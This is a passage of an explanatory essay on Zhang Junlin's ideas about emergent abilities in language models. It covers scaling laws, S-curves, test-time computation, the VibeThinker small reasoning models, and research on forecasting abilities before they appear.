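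Circuits might also appear abruptly as models grow. Zhang cites Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, for the idea that larger models learn more of the less important features. He doesn't use their explanation of sudden abilities, which would help his case. They suppose that a model's knowledge consists of separate skills, each of which it has either learned or not, and that it learns the most useful ones first. A prediction needs the k-th most common skill with a probability proportional to

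k^−(α+1)

where α is a positive constant. If each skill reduces the loss by the same amount on the predictions that need it, the loss still to be removed after n skills is roughly proportional to n^−α. If each skill also takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the model's size N, so this remaining loss is proportional to N^−α. That is the smooth decline in ordinary scaling laws, even though the model gains every skill suddenly.

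This is because most skills affect few predictions. In Pythia models, α was about 0.083, so the 1,000th skill affects about 150 times fewer predictions than the 10th. Learning the 1,000th skill barely changes the average loss, but greatly improves the few predictions that depend on it.

The researchers tested this on an artificial task made of 500 puzzles, some much more common than others. For each puzzle, networks below a rough threshold size failed and larger ones succeeded, while the average loss fell smoothly. This shows that the mechanism can work, but the researchers had built the task from separate skills. In real Pythia models, the loss on some tokens dropped abruptly at one size, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. As in the experiments of Baherwani and colleagues, exact-match scoring can't explain the abrupt drops. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most predictions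 depend on many skills, which would make sudden improvement the exception.

*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) found that this theory accurately predicts how quickly the loss falls with model size, but usually underestimates how quickly it falls with training steps. The theory assumes that the time needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to how often it appears. Zhang also expects frequent features to come first. That order may be right, but models seem to learn rare skills sooner than the theory assumes.

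The explanation Zhang considers less likely can also account for a jump. Suppose a small model has the right circuit, but a competing circuit favours a wrong answer. As models grow, the right circuit may gradually strengthen relative to the other, but a test that scores only the model's top answer will show a jump when the right circuit becomes the stronger one. The jump would then be the measurement effect that Schaeffer and colleagues describe, with competing circuits as its cause.

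An experiment could distinguish between these possibilities using models of closely spaced sizes, trained on the same text from several random starting points, and a task on which their scores jump. Researchers would find the circuit in a model that succeeds, then look for it in slightly smaller models that fail. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes this search more practical by introducing a way to trace circuits directly through neurons.

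If weakening a rival circuit made a failing model give the right answer, the model already had a working circuit that the rival was overriding. Zhang's preferred explanation would gain support if researchers found no trace of the working circuit and weakening rivals didn't help, although a small model might do the task in a different way that they had missed.

They would also need to measure how much the circuit raises the probability of the right answer at each model size. A sharp rise would mean that the network changes suddenly, while a steady one would mean that the jump comes from the scoring. Training the failing models for longer would show whether they were too small to build the circuit or had not had enough time.

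## Whether further scaling will bring unpredictable abilities

In his 2023 essay, Zhang holds that more training data and more parameters give a model a more detailed picture of the world. He does not forecast which abilities a larger model will gain, or when. His account does suggest some expectations, though he does not state them himself. If complex tasks need circuits that only large models complete, even larger models should complete circuits that no model has yet. And if training teaches frequent patterns first, the abilities still missing should depend on rare patterns, so each should require more data and computation than the last. His views from 2025 deal mostly with this growing need for data and computation.

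### Growth in S-curves

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes a long chain of thought before it answers. The company trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. Zhang responded with an article, 从Deepseek R1看Scaling Law ("Looking at the future of scaling laws through DeepSeek R1"). *Does the New Reasoning Paradigm (Query+CoT+Answer) Support a New Scaling Law?*, by his friend Li Wei (立委, 2025), describes the discussion that followed.

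Li Wei quotes a list of highlights by a Professor Bai. According to the list, growth follows an S-curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again near a ceiling. Language ability came first because training text contains a lot of linguistic knowledge. Common sense is sparser in the text, so it took more computation and formed a second curve. Logical reasoning is sparser still, and extracting it from ordinary text by brute force is inefficient, so reinforcement learning on synthetic data is more sensible.

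The S-curve is more likely Zhang's own view than an objection his peers raised against him. In *The Three-Stage Scaling Laws Large Language Models* (2025), Li Wei calls him one of the earliest advocates in China of three S-curves of scaling.

A more detailed summary, *Can S‑Curve Theory Explain the Limits of Large‑Model Scaling Laws?*, posted by an account called Architect, probably condenses the same article. It names no original author, but it describes the same curves, and BestHub, the site that carries it, dates it two days before Li Wei's post. It gives performance P at computation C as

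P(C) = P_max / (1 + e^(−K(C − C₀)))

Here P_max is the ceiling, C₀ is the midpoint of the rise, and K is its steepness. K is larger for abilities with a high "density", the share of training tokens that carry signals for that ability. To improve reasoning, a developer should therefore add code, mathematics and science problems, and put many of them late in pre-training.

If this theory is Zhang's, it fits badly with his 2023 essay. Under the theory, reasoning has a low density and so a small K, which means it should improve more gradually than anything else, but in the essay complex tasks are the ones that improve suddenly. The summary is also wrong that several S-curves always add up to another S-curve. That is true if they rise at about the same time. If one ability rises early and another much later, the total rises, levels off and rises again, and someone watching while it was level would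 be surprised by the next rise.

The early part of an S-curve also doesn't show how high its ceiling is. For example, two curves with K = 1 might have ceilings of 100 and 200, with the second curve's midpoint 0.7 units later. Three units before the first curve's midpoint, their values are 4.7 and 4.8. No realistic measurement would distinguish them there, yet the second ends up twice as high. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* accepts that all growth flattens eventually, but criticizes people who use this to answer forecasts of AI progress. The criticism is fair, since their answer doesn't specify when growth will flatten.

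### Three places to spend computation

According to Li Wei, Zhang observed that since OpenAI's reasoning model o1, people had recognised two scaling laws besides the one for pre-training. One relates performance to the computation used for reinforcement learning, and the other to the computation used while answering.

Li Wei doubted that answer-time computation had its own curve. R1's users could switch on its chain of thought, but they could not control how long it ran, because the model had learned that in training. Without a way to vary the computation, they could not plot performance against it. Li Wei reports that Zhang agreed this was true for the time being. Li Wei then softened his position after trying OpenAI's "deep research" feature, which let the same model work for up to ten minutes instead of one or two and produced different results.

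Zhang's group later built a method whose computation is easy to adjust. Xu and colleagues had their 3-billion-parameter model, VibeThinker-3B, write 32 solutions to each problem and extract five key claims from each solution. The model then tried to verify or refute every claim. A solution's weight was the share of its claims that passed, raised to the fifth power, so a single failure cut the weight from 1 to 0.33. The method chose the answer with the greatest total weight. This raised the score on HMMT25, a mathematics competition, from 89.3 to 95.4. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score rose only from 70.2 to 72.9. Two settings per test are too few to fit a scaling law, but the extra computation clearly helped more on some questions than on others.

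Li Wei also argued in February 2025 that even if a model could solve an extremely hard problem by computing for a week, this would not establish a curve that anyone could extrapolate.

The release of Grok 3 by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, revived discussion of the returns on the three kinds of scaling. *Do Scaling Laws Still Hold?*, by NewBeeNLP, and *Does Scaling Law Still Hold for Grok 3?*, by Architect, seem to summarise the same Chinese text. Neither names the text's author, so its views cannot be credited to Zhang. The text ranks answer-time computation as the best use of a fixed budget, followed by reinforcement learning and then pre-training.

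The text attributes the poor return on pre-training to a shortage of new data. Under the scaling law given earlier, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, adding parameters while the number of training tokens D stays fixed shrinks only the term A/N^α, so the loss keeps falling but can never go below E + B/D^β. A developer with ten times the computation would ideally train a model about three times as large on about three times as much data. If the data can't triple, the model has to grow more to use the same computation, and the loss falls less.

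Zhang guesses that xAI spends so heavily on pre-training because a larger base model gains more from reinforcement learning, and the result in turn limits what answer-time computation can achieve. A developer who had used up the cheaper methods would go back to enlarging the base model. *Kinetics: Rethinking Test-Time Scaling Laws* supports part of this. It analyzed models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and found that answer-time computation was more effective in models above a threshold size, once memory access was taken into account.

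The ranking itself is less well supported. Neither summary includes measurements for it, and both discuss a tenfold increase in Grok 3's computation, although *Grok 3 Scales Up* notes that xAI had not disclosed the amount. If each method follows an S-curve, the ranking will also change as the methods mature.

### What the VibeThinker models show about size

The VibeThinker models are better evidence than most for separating the effects of model size and training. Both technical reports list Zhang's work address as one of two contacts, without specifying each author's contribution.

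The training method has two main stages. In the first, the model learns from worked solutions. The researchers save copies of it during training and, for each branch of mathematics, pick the copy with the best chance of solving a problem at least once in several attempts. They then average the parameters of the chosen copies. This is meant to give the model many different ways of solving a problem, even if its first attempt is often wrong.

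Reinforcement learning follows, and concentrates on problems the model solves about half the time. If p is the share of attempts that succeed, Xu and colleagues multiply the learning signal by e^(−λD), where

D = p ln(2p) + (1 − p) ln(2(1 − p))

D is zero at p = 0.5 and grows as p approaches 0 or 1. With λ = 1, a problem the model solves nine times in ten gets a weight of 0.69.

For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, these stages cost about $7,800 in rented computing, compared with $294,000 for the equivalent training of DeepSeek R1. The $7,800 does not include pre-training the base model, which the group took from the Qwen family.

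| Model | Parameters | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model of VibeThinker-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 4.3 | 16.4 |
| VibeThinker-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 74.4 | 46.7 |
| SmolLM3 | 3 billion | 36.7 | 41.7 |
| VibeThinker-3B | 3 billion | 91.4 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 79.8 | 76.2 |
| LongCat Flash | 560 billion | 90.6 | 81.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 93.1 | 82.4 |

On the mathematics test, two models with 3 billion parameters are 55 points apart, while VibeThinker-3B and a model more than 180 times its size are less than a point apart. Memorised answers are an unlikely explanation, because the base model of the smaller VibeThinker came out in September 2024, before the 2025 competition. VibeThinker-3B also passed 123 of 128 attempts at programming problems from contests held in April and May 2026, one more than OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Those attempts covered only 32 different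 problems, so the comparison with GPT-5.2 is rough, but VibeThinker-3B's pass rate is still high.

Xu and colleagues conclude that reasoning on problems with checkable answers can be compressed into a small core of parameters, while broad knowledge needs many. They call this the Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis. They add that a 3-billion-parameter model has not matched the leading models overall.

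The hypothesis is well supported for mathematics but less so for knowledge. Their own comparison includes Qwen3.5-4B, which is only slightly larger than VibeThinker-3B but scores six points higher on GPQA-Diamond and comes within about six points of DeepSeek V3.2. Differences in training must explain part of the gap they attribute to size. GPQA-Diamond also tests reasoning, so it is not a clean measure of stored knowledge. The base model scored 16.4, below the 25 expected from random guessing on four-option questions, probably because it often failed to give a usable answer. Some of its later improvement may have come from learning to give one.

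VibeThinker-3B may not show that large models are unnecessary, because it learned from solutions written by "strong teacher models", which already had the ability. It did not have to learn the ability from ordinary text. Such abilities may still appear first in large models, with small ones learning from them later.

Before each round of reinforcement learning, the researchers removed every problem that the 3-billion-parameter model never solved, so the model trained only on problems it already had some chance of solving. In terms of Zhang's two explanations of failure, this looks more like strengthening a weak circuit than building a missing one, although the model's earlier training on worked solutions may have built that circuit.

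Predictions of the model size at which an ability will appear soon go out of date, because models keep gaining capability per parameter. Researchers at Tsinghua University describe a "Densing Law", in which the best open models' capability per parameter doubled about every 3.5 months from February 2023 to April 2025. At that rate, an ability that needed 13 billion parameters would need about 1.2 billion a year later. The law describes a trend across models, and any single ability could depart from it.

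### Forecasting an ability before it appears

A developer can forecast a planned model's performance in two steps, first predicting its pre-training loss from the amount of computation, then predicting its test score from that loss. The second step is harder, but the first works well and is still improving. In *Predictable Scale (Part II)*, Li, Zheng and colleagues present Farseer, a formula that fits the loss across model and data sizes significantly better than the earlier Chinchilla law.

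Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Salience Vector*, attribute the difficulty to the loss weighting errors on all tokens equally. In a page of worked algebra, most tokens are routine, and a few decide whether the solution is right. A model could lower its loss by improving on the routine tokens without solving any more problems. Ge and colleagues propose weighting tokens by their importance for a particular ability.

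Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models of different sizes on different amounts of the same text. Models with the same loss got about the same test scores, whatever their size. On some tasks, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell below a threshold and then rose, even when the researchers used continuous measures.

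Researchers who know the loss threshold for a task can use a scaling law to estimate which planned model will cross it, but they can find the threshold only by testing models that have already crossed it. So although Du and colleagues define emergent abilities by loss instead of size, they keep the condition that nobody can predict these abilities by extrapolating from models with higher loss. Their result is also limited to one training corpus and to models without further training. The VibeThinker models gained most of their mathematical ability after pre-training, and a threshold in pre-training loss does not help predict those gains.

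In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) compare about 100 public models instead of training new ones. They assume that a few underlying capabilities explain the models' scores on many tests, and that model families differ only in how efficiently they turn computation into those capabilities. Under this assumption, several supposedly emergent abilities follow smooth S-curves that can be predicted from smaller models. They also predict GPT-4's performance as an agent, carrying out tasks over many steps, from its scores on simpler tests. GPT-4 already existed, so this tested the method without forecasting an unknown model.

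The early part of an S-curve reveals little about its ceiling, but the curve is still useful here because a test score has a known ceiling of 100%. Only the midpoint and steepness have to be estimated, and a few models scoring measurably above chance can be enough for that. If every available model scores at chance, the curve doesn't help.

Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, looked for information in that flat stretch by sorting a test's questions by difficulty. As models grew, performance on hard questions first got worse and then better, while performance on easy questions rose, dipped and then rose steadily. The two patterns cancelled out for a while, so the overall score barely changed until performance on easy questions began its second rise, when the score rose sharply. Using only models below the threshold, they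 fitted a separate curve to each group and combined the results to predict where the overall score would start to rise sharply and how it would continue.

This counts as a forecast because it uses no models from beyond the jump, although Wu and Lo could check it only against models that others had already trained. The dip also bears on Zhang's theory. A model that only lacked a circuit should stay at chance, so one that gets worse has presumably learned something that favours a wrong answer. That is closer to Zhang's idea of competing circuits than to his idea of missing ones, but it is an inference, as Wu and Lo did not examine the networks' insides.

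Developers may be able to forecast a model's factual knowledge without test scores from earlier models. Jiang, Ming Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scaling*, estimate before training how much factual information a model will retain from its corpus. A developer can count how often a fact occurs in the corpus, but can't search in a comparable way for a proof technique that the model will have to assemble from parts. Most of the abilities that Zhang Junlin set out to explain also have to be assembled from parts.
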